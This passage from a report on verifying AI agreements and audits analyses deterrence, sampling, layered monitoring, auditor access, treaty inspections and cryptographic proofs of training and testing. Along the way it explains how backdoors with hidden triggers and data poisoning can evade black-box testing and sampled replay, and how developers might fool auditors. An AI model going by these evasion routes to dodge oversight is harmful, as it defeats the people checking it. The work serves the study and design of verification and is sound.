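The time a state has to react to a violation may shrink while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading state and a follower six months behind. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so the time the follower would need to catch up after breaking it falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. The less time the leader has to react, the more monitoring it takes to deter a secret advance. After about 19 months in this example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the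 states. If monitoring cost half as much, that point would come after about 32 months. The inputs come from a scenario and are not estimates of any real country's capabilities. Still, a verification budget that is adequate at signing might be too small two years later.

Being caught harms a cheat only if somebody acts on the detection. During the INF debate, the Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* argued that the US had not reacted effectively to Soviet violations since 1961, so the Soviets had kept their gains and suffered little in return. The think tank was campaigning for penalties in the treaty, but its reasoning is consistent with the inequality, which implies that even excellent detection barely deters if *L* is close to zero. Work on AI has often left the response to violations open. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce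 AI agreements, stops at detection and does not specify what response would deter a violation.

Verification can also reduce *G*. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers security hardware for AI chips, argues that a well-designed agreement with verification would make it harder for a violating state to build a large lead. The paper acknowledges that such an agreement might seem less stable at first, because a state could abandon it suddenly.

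An established developer has a lot to lose if caught, but an anonymous reseller's *L* is almost zero, so the chance of catching the reseller would have to be close to 100%. Between states, the verifier has to guess both *L* and *G*, so a cautious verifier would aim for a chance of detection well above the minimum.

Deterring cheating and reassuring the other side are different aims, and the US listed them separately for the INF Treaty (Reagan Library, 1988). If *L* is 900, an 11% chance of detection deters a prover who calculates correctly, but one who miscalculates and cheats anyway has an 89% chance of going undetected. Finding nothing in such a search would also do little to reassure the verifier, lowering a 20% suspicion of a hidden run only to about 18%.

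Baker and colleagues mention 90% as an example of the confidence a verifier might accept that the other side is complying. How thorough a search the verifier needs to reach that level depends on how suspicious it was beforehand. If it thought there was a 20% chance of cheating, it needs a search that would find a hidden run at least 56% of the time. If it thought the chance was 50%, the search would have to find one at least 89% of the time. Rivals who deeply distrust each other therefore need better checks to reach the same confidence, even if neither is cheating.

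### What random samples can find

A verifier who cannot read every record can inspect some at random. If a share *r* of the records breaks the rule, the chance that *n* random checks find no violation is (1 − *r*)^*n*. When 1% of the records break the rule, 300 checks find at least one violation about 95% of the time. When only 0.1% do, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks to have the same chance of finding one. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks work about as well on a million records as on a hundred thousand.

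The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every violation they see. An inspector who recognises only half of them needs 600 checks instead of 300. The calculation also assumes that the prover does not know in advance which records the verifier will choose.

Sampling works well for detecting widespread carelessness. If a company promised to filter dangerous requests and its filter failed on 1% of them, a regulator could discover this with a small sample. A state hiding one forbidden run among 1,000 declared jobs is much harder to catch. A verifier that examines 300 of the jobs has only a 30% chance of including the forbidden run, and it would have to examine 950 to reach 95%. Baker and colleagues warn that small violations may be hard to distinguish from statistical noise when verification relies on sampling and approximation. A sample drawn from the prover's own records also cannot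 include a run that the prover left out of them.

### Combining six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification for international agreements, so that a state that cheats and defeats one layer still has to defeat the others. One layer uses security features inside AI chips. Two use separate devices that either intercept the data passing between chips or measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

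Suppose each of the six layers has a 40% chance of catching a given violation, a figure invented for this example. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all six miss it is 0.6^6, or just under 5%, so together they catch it about 95% of the time.

A shared weakness removes some or all of this advantage. In the extreme case, where one trick defeats either all six layers or none, six layers are no better than one and the chance of detection stays at 40%. If there is instead a 30% chance that the prover has found a way round all six at once, the combined chance of detection falls from 95% to 67%.

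Some of the layers share weaknesses. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, so a small, loyal team could defeat both. If several layers relied on the same chip register, they might all miss any chip not listed in it.

Baker and colleagues also expect that cheats could get around the chip features and separate devices until researchers make substantial progress on them. That leaves the three layers that rely on people. With each catching 40% of violations, the three would together catch 78% if they were independent, or 64% if whistleblowing and interviews always failed together.

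Extra layers help only against the kinds of cheating they cover. If all six layers covered the declared data centres but only two could detect a hidden one, the chance of catching it would be 64%. Since a cheat will pick the least well-covered route, a verifier with money for another layer should probably spend it there.

### False alarms

More checks also mean more false alarms. Suppose a verifier checks 100 data centres every week and each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. That makes 5,200 checks and about five false alarms a year. If a real violation occurs once in ten years and the checks catch it 90% of the time, the verifier would see about 52 false alarms over the decade and, most likely, one real alarm. Any single alarm would then have less than a 2% chance of being real.

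If a regulator gets five false alarms a year, an official can resolve each one by asking the company for its logs and perhaps sending an inspector. Between rival states, a head of government could be given the same signal as evidence that the other side has started racing to develop AI. If that government resumed its own forbidden work as a precaution, the agreement would end because of a faulty sensor.

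The verifier can reduce false alarms by checking every alarm with a second, independent test. If the second test wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms, a confirmed false alarm occurs about once in 19 years. But if the second test also misses one real violation in ten, the chance of detection drops from 90% to 81%. The second test also takes time that the verifier may need for a response. States have a harder problem than regulators because they may want both a higher chance of detection and fewer false alarms from the same equipment.

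They can also agree in advance on what happens after an alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first request clarification, then investigate the specific site or people, and then use more intrusive checks if doubts remain. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the prover switch off some of its computers during the investigation. The INF Treaty established a special commission for such questions, and Shultz told senators that the US would call a meeting immediately if it detected suspicious activity.

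Punishing provers for false alarms weakens deterrence. If an honest prover faces a chance *f* of a wrongful penalty, it loses *fL* on average, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises to (*G* + *fL*)/(*G* + *L*). With *G* at 100, *L* at 900 and a 5% chance of a wrongful penalty, the required chance of detection rises from 10% to 14.5%. But if the parties ignore doubtful alarms, a cheat could assemble a serious violation from several ambiguous ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could discourage this by imposing part of a penalty, or by imposing it with some probability.

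### Whether states always need more confidence

Rival states often need more confidence than regulators because more is at stake and the party proving a claim has greater powers, but these reasons don't apply to every agreement. Brundage and colleagues recommend lower assurance levels where a mistake would be less serious and higher ones where the risks worry people more or a company has strong incentives to cut corners.

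Suppose two governments promise to have their developers publish safety test results in a common format. If *G* were only 5 and the embarrassment of exposure counted as a loss of 50, a 10% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating, so an AAL-1 audit might satisfy both governments.

A domestic regulator deciding whether to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon faces much higher stakes. Deterrence will not protect the public from a company that mistakenly believes its model is safe. Fines also cannot keep growing with the possible harm, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a company stood to gain 100 from an early release and could lose at most 50, the chance of detection would have to exceed 67% to deter it, however many people the model might kill. Brundage and colleagues accept that advances in AI could make AAL-4 necessary for domestic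 regulation alone.

When checks cannot give enough confidence, the parties can sometimes choose a rule that is easier to verify. Nitze said that START, the proposed treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, would need more extensive monitoring than the INF Treaty because it would limit the number of weapons instead of banning them. One confirmed missile proves that a ban has been violated, but inspectors have to count missiles to verify a limit. Similarly, banning all training at a particular data centre might require less exact measurements than allowing training up to 10^26 operations. But the ban would also stop the owner from using the site for smaller, harmless training runs.

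## What the verifier is allowed to see

A ban on training at one data centre may be easier to verify than a limit, but inspectors can confirm it only if the owner lets them in. A verifier needs the prover's permission for most other evidence too. An appendix to the 2026 auditing paper by Brundage and colleagues lists more than 30 kinds of access a developer could give an auditor, from queries to the model to a seat at internal meetings. Each kind helps verify only some claims, and most expose something the developer would rather keep private.

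### Querying the model

With black-box access, a verifier sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries provide evidence about the actual system instead of a description of it, work on any kind of model, and are easy to repeat. But a developer that runs the machines could show auditors a different model from the one it sells, so the paper goes too far when it says the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice.

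Queries can refute the test claim. If the developer reported that the model gave no useful help with a weapons question, one detailed and correct answer would be enough. Queries are much weaker evidence that the model is safe. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they tend to miss failures that ordinary tests don't trigger. One such failure is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. If the trigger were five words in a fixed order, from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be about 3 × 10^23 candidates. Trying them all at a million queries a second would take about ten billion years.

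When a model refuses a test question, auditors can't easily tell whether it is unable to answer or its safeguards are blocking the answer. They therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, and for permission to turn off the filters that screen inputs and outputs. This access lets them estimate what the model could do if its safeguards failed. They still need the released version to test how well the safeguards work. Sharing the unguarded model is risky for the developer, because a dishonest auditor could use it to plan a cyberattack.

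None of this helps with the no-other-run claim. The model gives the same answers whether or not its developer has trained another one.

### Looking inside the model

Grey-box access also lets an auditor see some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Suppose the model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who can only read outputs needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, while one who can read the probabilities can calculate the chance of that answer directly.

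White-box access covers everything, including the weights. In 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading proprietary model that had gone beyond black-box access and a few documents, and they argued for several reasons that this was too little. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to bring out dormant abilities. Other researchers had found that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo a model's safety training.

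White-box access can also support negative claims that queries can't. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. An auditor could collect any number of conversations without flattery and still miss the ones that contain it. Showing that the model's internal states did not differ between conservative and liberal users would be much stronger evidence. Casper and colleagues admit that these techniques are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled them up to a thorough analysis of a large model.

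Later work mostly supports their case. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) cite experiments from 2025 in which researchers manipulated a model's internals and found dangerous abilities that queries had missed entirely. They also add time as a separate kind of access. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests but not design new ones or repeat those that fail, so a week of access to the weights may achieve little.

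Researchers define the access labels differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. A contract or treaty that required "grey-box access" without listing what that included would be open to dispute.

An auditor with full access to the weights can examine the finished model in as much detail as time allows and still not know what else the developer has trained.

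### Records and buildings

For that, a verifier needs access to information about how the developer built and runs its systems, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. Training data helps with the test claim because an auditor can search it for the weapons questions. If the data contained them, a good score would mean little. But the auditor also needs a reason to believe that the developer really used this data.

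Auditors can use the developer's own test results to decide where to look next and to tell whether the published score was a lucky one, but developers often disclose very few of these results. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI told METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR had to take that statement on trust.

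Logs of computing jobs are direct evidence for checking the claim that there was no other run, because they list what ran on which chips and for how long. The developer may have left a run out of the logs, so the verifier also needs compute accounting. Logs from the deployed service help check the claim about testing, because they show which version of the model answered customers.

Board minutes, approval emails and records of internal complaints can show who approved the release and whether the safety team objected. They support a claim that the company followed its own procedure, but a company can follow its procedure and still release a dangerous model. These records may also help check a claim that the company did no other training runs, since a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars probably required someone's signed approval.

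Finally, a verifier can visit the data centre. Harack and colleagues expect an inspector to see the building's layout, what hardware it holds and how that hardware is connected. This supports claims about how many chips the owner has and whether they could work together on a large run, but not about what they are computing, because a rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors also can't watch all of the world's millions of AI chips, so Harack and colleagues suggest one full check of each site, followed by visits to small parts of it.

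### How developers protect secrets at home

The deeper an auditor's access, the more damage a leak could do. Even an auditor who sees only the probabilities the model assigns to words may be able to work out part of its internal design. An auditor who works for several developers might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may well pose a greater risk of this, because AI companies constantly recruit each other's researchers.

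Financial auditors have handled similar secrets for decades, and most proposals for verifying AI claims copy their methods. Auditors sign a confidentiality agreement and a contract that lists what they may examine and how they may store the results. The most sensitive documents stay in a reading room on the company's premises, where auditors work under escort on devices the company supplies and monitors. Their user accounts give access only to what the task requires and expire when it ends.

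A company can also divide the auditors into teams that see different evidence. When one firm considers buying a competitor, it often sets up a "clean team", whose members see the competitor's confidential figures but take no part in decisions where those figures would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest the same for AI audits. One team could read the training code and another the results of the weapons test, while the lead auditor received only their conclusions. But a person who sees half the evidence may not notice that it contradicts the other half.

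Auditors can do some white-box work without holding the weights, by sending their analysis to the developer's servers and having the developer return the results. Casper and colleagues warn that certain results, such as the weights multiplied by the model's internal signals, might let an auditor reconstruct the weights. They want a procedure in which the developer can object to a request and a third party decides. Cryptography and special hardware may eventually allow more of this kind of auditing.

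The auditor has secrets to protect too, especially its test questions about weapons. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that also prevent the company from watching or influencing the tests.

These arrangements work largely because courts can enforce them. An auditor who leaks can lose a licence, pay damages or, in some cases, face prosecution. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets standards for auditors of listed companies, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act contains rules on their independence. If lawmakers extended similar rules to audits of AI companies, a company could rely on them when it opened its records to a licensed auditor.

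A company may still refuse access. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference from any refusal without an adequate reason. They point to existing accounting standards, under which an auditor who cannot get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one. Either response is milder than presuming guilt, but it would hurt a developer whose customers or insurers insist on a clean report. Brundage and colleagues add that someone independent should settle disputes quickly, because a company could otherwise delay the audit until after the release.

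### The transparency-security trade-off

A government that admits a rival's inspectors loses most of this protection. The inspectors' employer is the party most likely to benefit from a leak, and it will reward them for one. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have much the same immunity as diplomats, so the host cannot simply prosecute them for spying, and they go home with everything they remember. Export controls can also forbid a company to show certain technology to foreign nationals, so foreign inspectors may be legally barred from seeing some of what a domestic auditor sees.

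A state needs to reveal information to prove compliance, but revealing it may make the state less secure. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off. They take the idea from a 2020 article in which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked why arms control is so rare. Inspectors who count missiles at a base also learn about its defences, and may even discover that the host is weaker than it pretends.

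The payoffs used earlier for states A and B show how the trade-off can prevent an agreement. Joint restraint was worth 3 to each state and a joint race 1, and the chance of timely detection had to exceed one third to deter cheating. Suppose inspectors may enter a share *x* of a state's data centres, detect a forbidden run with probability *x*, and learn secrets that reduce the host's payoff by 4*x*. Restraint is then worth 3 − 4*x* to the host, which prefers it to a race only if *x* is below one half. Deterrence needs *x* above one third, so the two states could agree to inspections at 40% of sites, for example. If the loss were 8*x* instead, the host would accept inspectors at less than a quarter of its sites, which is too few to deter cheating. The states would then race even though both would prefer joint restraint.

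According to Harack and colleagues, how severe the problem is depends partly on how sensitive the information is. Knowing the precise location of every AI chip would help an inspector check an inventory, but it would also give an attacker a list of targets, a risk that matters much more to an army than to a bank.

The severity of the trade-off also depends on how much an inspection reveals beyond the fact in question. The difference between offensive and defensive work in biology is small, so inspectors under the Biological Weapons Convention would have had to collect information about civilian biotechnology, possibly including trade secrets. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the US rejected one proposed method of verification over concerns about proprietary information. A method that proved compliance would avoid the trade-off if it revealed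 nothing else, or only what the other side's spies already knew.

Brundage and colleagues think it safest to assume that competing governments will not give each other deep access, though they note that the superpowers did inspect each other's missile sites. They suggest independent auditors as go-betweens. But a government would still have to trust the auditor to keep its secrets and believe that the other side has not bribed or threatened the auditor.

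### Managed access to chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with the trade-off by letting the host hide some things from inspectors. Any member that suspects another of a violation can demand a challenge inspection, a visit to the suspected site at short notice. The host cannot refuse the inspection, but it can negotiate what the inspectors see, an arrangement the convention calls managed access.

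The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. The two sides then settle the boundary of the area to inspect, while the team watches the exits so that nobody can drive evidence away. The host must let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival in the country. Before then, it may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may insist that the team test samples only for the presence of relevant chemicals, because a full analysis could reveal a commercial recipe. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all.

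In return, a host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to settle the doubt another way. If it closes a room, for example, it might offer a sample from the room's drain. The inspectors normally have up to 84 hours. They report how much access and cooperation they received, so other governments can judge whether the host hid more than it needed to.

Managed access helped make the Chemical Weapons Convention acceptable, but it is unknown how well it would work in a real confrontation, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

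### Information barriers for warheads

Nuclear inspectors have a harder task when the object they need to check contains the secret. A treaty might require a state to dismantle warheads, and its rival would want to confirm that the containers hold warheads. Plutonium emits gamma rays and neutrons that a detector can measure through the wall of a container. But the full measurement could reveal details of the weapon's design, so no nuclear state would share it.

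An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, analyses it internally and shows the inspector only a green or a red light. The parties first agree on a few attributes to check, so the light might turn green if the object contains plutonium, the mix of isotopes is typical of weapons, and the mass exceeds a set figure. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative, but the work did not lead to an agreement to use them.

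The mass threshold has to stay fixed. If an inspector could change it after each yes-or-no answer, every answer could halve the range of possible masses, and ten answers would narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width.

Both sides also need to trust the device. The host fears a hidden memory or transmitter, while the inspectors fear a hidden switch that turns the light green. One remedy is to build several identical copies to a design that both sides have studied. The inspectors choose one copy at random for the measurement and take the others apart. The copy used for the measurement then stays with the host. If the host has rigged one copy out of ten, and the inspectors can recognise the change, they find it nine times in ten.

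A green light means only that the object passed the three tests above. A lump of weapons-grade plutonium in a box could pass them without being a warhead, much as a model can pass an agreed safety test without being safe.

### Where the analogy to AI fails

The worst possible leak from an AI inspection is the loss of the whole system, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. A spy who learned something about a warhead's design would still need plutonium, factories and years of work to build one. If each weight takes up one byte, a trillion of them fit on a two-terabyte drive the size of a matchbox, and the owner may not notice the theft because the original stays in place. A host therefore has good reason to keep foreign inspectors away from any machine that could copy the weights.

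Data centres also offer inspectors much less physical evidence than chemical or nuclear sites do. A chemical sample or a radiation measurement can show what is in a plant or container, but chips are general-purpose machines that look nearly the same whatever they compute. Harack and colleagues think that an inspector using only human senses would be exceedingly unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive in a data centre. The host therefore risks little by allowing a visit, but the rival learns nothing from the visit alone about whether the work inside is legal.

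In a chemical plant, the host can often cover its secrets and leave the evidence in view. An AI developer may not be able to do this, because the secrets and the evidence may be in the same file. For example, the code for a training run would help show that the run stayed under 10^26 operations, but it may also contain the methods that put the developer ahead of its rivals.

A digital information barrier would be a computer that reads the code or the model and reports only whether it complies. It would work well for a fixed question, such as whether a run exceeded the limit or a model scored below a set mark, but much less well for a good audit. Auditors who follow the advice of Casper and colleagues try unplanned tests when a result makes them suspicious, and a host will not approve an open-ended series of questions in advance.

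### Physical access in place of missing technology

Many of the ideal tools for verifying an AI agreement do not exist yet, but Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often substitute for them. Their clearest example is locating AI chips. A chip could prove its own location by exchanging timed signals with servers around the world. This would require better protection against tampering, and most chips now in use would need a second processor added. Governments could instead send inspectors to each declared data centre to count the chips and install cameras to make sure that nobody moves them, and they could start immediately.

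Access can also partly replace technology for verifying claims about computation, if inspectors are allowed to control how the chips are wired together. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry text to and from users, but not the huge volumes of data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code.

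One objection is that governments will not agree to this. Russia halted inspections under New START, its nuclear treaty with the US, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, and the US then revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. A scheme that depends on visits stops working when the host refuses them. Scher and Thiergart accept that the access they need may be politically difficult to obtain, and they assume strong political will from the start.

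Governments have accepted very intrusive inspections when they cared enough about the result. Wasil and colleagues report that under the first START treaty, inspectors kept a permanent presence at some of the other side's sites and examined every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item the treaty limited. The treaty's verification protocol was 500 pages long, according to Harack and colleagues. A data centre that serves ordinary customers is probably less sensitive than a missile factory, so a government that wanted an agreement could plausibly admit inspectors to count chips and check cables. Inspection is a much less convincing substitute for the missing technology where the verifier has to read code, training records or weights, because greater access would reveal what the technology was meant to protect.

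### What each verifier would see

In the running example, the rival state may need the most confidence of the three verifiers but would see much less than the regulator.

| Verifier | For the test claim | For the no-other-run claim |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate customer | The model on sale, through queries; an auditor's published summary | The developer's word, or an auditor's conclusion if one exists |
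| National regulator, or auditors working for it | The model with and without safeguards; its internals, on the developer's premises; full test results; papers on the release decision | Chip inventories, computing logs, budgets and board minutes; the data centres themselves |
| Rival state | A pass or fail from an agreed test, run on a machine that both states trust | Chip counts, building layouts and cabling at declared sites; a yes or no on whether the declared work stayed under the limit |

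The pass-or-fail and yes-or-no results in the last row both depend on computers that two hostile governments would trust with the same secret. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough for this against a well-resourced state.

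## Checking declared models, training runs and tests

A verifier with the developer's files could easily check the test claim by loading the weights, running the agreed weapons test and comparing the score with the published one. Developers refuse to hand over their files because anyone with the weights can run the model. Researchers have therefore designed ways to check files that stay secret, and most of these designs combine some or all of the same five steps.

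| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | Weights, code, training data, test records | A short string that fixes each file | The developer commits to files it never used |
| Open the files in a protected computer | The encrypted files and a program that both sides have approved | A signed report of which program ran | Someone breaks the hardware or forges the signature |
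| Rerun a sample | Saved stages of the training, or the test questions | A match or mismatch with the committed records | The sample misses the false records |
| Release the result | Everything the program computed | A score, or only a pass or fail | The result reveals more than both sides agreed |
| Check the deployed model | Answers that real users received | A match or mismatch with the tested weights | The developer leaves some answers out of its records |

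### Fixing the files in advance

A cryptographic commitment is a short string that fixes the content of a file without revealing it. The developer computes it with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a string of, say, 64 characters. Changing even one of a model's trillion weights gives a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. If the developer publishes the string in January and opens the file to a verifier in June, the verifier can recompute the string and check whether the file has changed.

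Before hashing a short file, the developer adds a long random number to it. Otherwise, if the developer committed to a whole-number test score between 0 and 100, a rival could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched.

A training run produces too many files for the developer to publish a hash of each, so the usual solution is a Merkle tree. The developer hashes every file, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. To prove later that a file was one of a million under that root, the developer has to supply only the file and 20 hashes.

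*SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking that scientists carried out the training they report, shows how this works over a whole run. The scientist divides the run into segments of a fixed number of steps. For each segment, the scientist saves the weights at the start and end and records which data the model saw in between. After each full pass through the data, the scientist commits to all the saved files with one root. A random draw then picks the segments to check, using a number that did not exist at the time of the commitment, such as the next entry in a blockchain, so the scientist can't know in advance which segments will be checked. After the draw, the scientist can delete the other files to save storage, since one saved copy of a large model can fill several disks.

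The order of events matters just as much for the test claim. The developer has to commit to the weights before it learns the questions, or it could train the model on them first. A state worried about its secrets could also commit to its files now and open them a year later, when they are less sensitive, but a verifier who finds a violation that late may have lost the chance to respond.

But a commitment proves only that a file has not changed. A developer could commit to a harmless model, pass every test with it and sell a different one.

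### Opening the files in a protected computer

Someone still has to run the test on the real weights, and confidential computing lets them do so without seeing the weights. The processor keeps the data encrypted except inside a protected area, often called an enclave, which even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Harack notes that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support confidential computing.

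The developer and the tester first agree on a program and inspect its code. The enclave loads the program, and the chip produces an attestation, a report that contains the program's hash and a signature made with a secret key inside the chip. Each side checks that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the hash matches the program it inspected. If both checks pass, the developer sends the key that decrypts the weights, and the tester sends the key that decrypts the questions. The program checks the weights against the commitment, runs the model on the questions and outputs the score.

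The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this kind of exchange. According to Harack, they showed how organisations could inspect code together and then run it on private data from several of them without revealing that data to one another. He thinks developers and government institutes could use the approach at scale today. This one demonstration is encouraging evidence that willing partners can organise such an exchange, but it did not test whether the system would withstand a partner who tried to cheat.

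The attestation is reliable only if the chip's key stays secret, because anyone who extracted it could sign a report for any program on any machine. Security researchers have successfully attacked several commercial confidential-computing products. The attestation also identifies the program that ran without checking it for flaws, so it would be valid even if the code had a flaw that both sides overlooked.

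### Rerunning the test or part of the training

Rerunning the test itself takes little compute, so a verifier can rerun all of it instead of a sample. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A thousand questions with answers of a thousand tokens each come to a million tokens. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, handles about two trillion tokens a day.

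An auditor who searches the declared training data for test questions needs to know that the developer used this data and no other. Repeating the full training run to check this is too expensive.

A verifier can check a declared training run by rerunning parts of it. The verifier loads the saved weights from the start of a segment, runs the training steps on the committed data, and compares the result with the committed weights from the end of the segment. Computer scientists proposed the basic idea in 2021 under the name "proof-of-learning".

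Honest reruns don't always match exactly, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order in which they add them. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips add millions of numbers in parallel, and the order can change with the software, the chip and the number of jobs running together. In some training operations, the order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. *SciCheck* therefore compares the distance between the rerun's final weights and the committed weights with the distance the weights moved during the segment. The verifier has to set a tolerance, and a careful cheat may be able to hide small changes within it.

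*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports the best recent results on limiting the extra time and memory that checks require. The system fingerprints the weights and data at every training step, links the fingerprints in a chain and replays a random 1% of the steps. When Liu and Sharma trained a model with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that become its weights), the checks slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. In tests where they secretly added, removed or swapped data, the system almost always caught changes large enough to matter for known poisoning attacks, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data. They also tried to alter a smaller finished model without changing its fingerprint, and the system detected every altered version they reported.

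The models ranged from 100 million to 2 billion parameters, much smaller than frontier models, and the secret changes were spread evenly over the run. A developer who wanted to cheat might concentrate them in a few steps. If 300 steps use undeclared data, replaying 1% of all the steps has about a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. If only five do, the chance is about 5%. Liu and Sharma cite research finding that poisoning a model takes nearly the same number of examples whatever the model's size. One step of a large run can take in thousands of documents, so a few steps may be enough to hide the poisoned examples. The verifier could replay more steps, but checking half of them would take about half as much compute as the original training.

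Liu and Sharma's system also relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machine and signs the records. They assume that the trainer cannot forge the program's behaviour or extract its code. This seems reasonable for a research group that wants to publish an honest result, but very optimistic for an intelligence agency that owns the machine.

A prover may also be able to design code and data that reproduce the committed weights in every rerun but misrepresent how it trained the model. Baker and colleagues list this problem as unsolved, and researchers still need tests that detect such fakes.

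### Proving a result without opening the files

Zero-knowledge proofs would let the developer keep its files on its own machines. They convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret data it depends on. The statement could be that the model with a particular commitment gets a particular score on the test.

The developer's computer rewrites the model's calculation as a huge set of equations. The verifier then sends random numbers as challenges, and the developer has to reply with values that fit the equations. If the developer changed any part of the calculation, its replies will almost certainly not fit. A common technique, sumcheck, reduces checking a sum of a billion terms to 30 short rounds of challenge and reply. Other steps hide the secret values, so the verifier learns only that the result is correct. The guarantee is mathematical, so nobody has to trust a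 chip maker.

The verifier can check such a proof in seconds or less, but producing it is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects published figures and adds new measurements of several systems. Proving that a model with 13 billion parameters processed 2,048 tokens correctly took about 13 minutes on one data-centre chip. Proving one step of fine-tuning took two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself.

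Two causes account for much of the computation and memory these proofs require. AI chips are fast because they work with short, imprecise numbers, while proofs need exact arithmetic, often on much longer numbers. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the software set aside about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it could run on a single chip only because it handled one layer at a time.

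These proofs are getting faster to generate. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cited an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, assuming a separate proof for every token. Newer systems prove the whole answer at once, although Xia and colleagues report published speeds of only 86 to 174 tokens a minute for two models with fewer than 300 million parameters. One company claims 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, which would be a huge improvement, but the claim comes from a blog post without peer review.

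*zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closest to what is needed to verify the test claim. The developer commits to its model, the auditor then chooses the test inputs, and the developer proves how the model performs on them. The computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long the training took. A proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with a little over 1 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and the auditor could check it in under half a second. At 131 seconds each, proofs for a thousand questions would take one chip about 36 hours.

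A developer could easily manage these times, but Xia and colleagues note that they cover only some of the model's operations, on inputs of 512 tokens. The method also proves only a single pass through the model, so it suits multiple-choice questions better than long written answers.

Long answers raise a further problem, because an expert may have to judge whether an answer would help someone build a weapon. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that, in a standard theoretical model, no zero-knowledge method works for every calculation that depends on outside answers such as human judgements. A proof becomes possible if the expert cryptographically signs each judgement. The verifier then has to trust the expert, but not the developer's report of what the expert said.

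Zero-knowledge proofs of a whole frontier training run are much further from being practical. If proving a run takes a thousand times as much compute as the training, proving a three-month run on the same chips would take about 250 years. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, are more hopeful, as their title indicates. A developer could instead prove only a random sample of the steps. Proving one step in a thousand would take about as much compute as the training itself, but would catch only widespread cheating.

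### Matching the deployed model to the tested one

By this stage, the verifier knows that one committed set of weights passed the test, but customers may be getting answers from a different set. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. Answers from 11 of the services were statistically inconsistent with the official weights.

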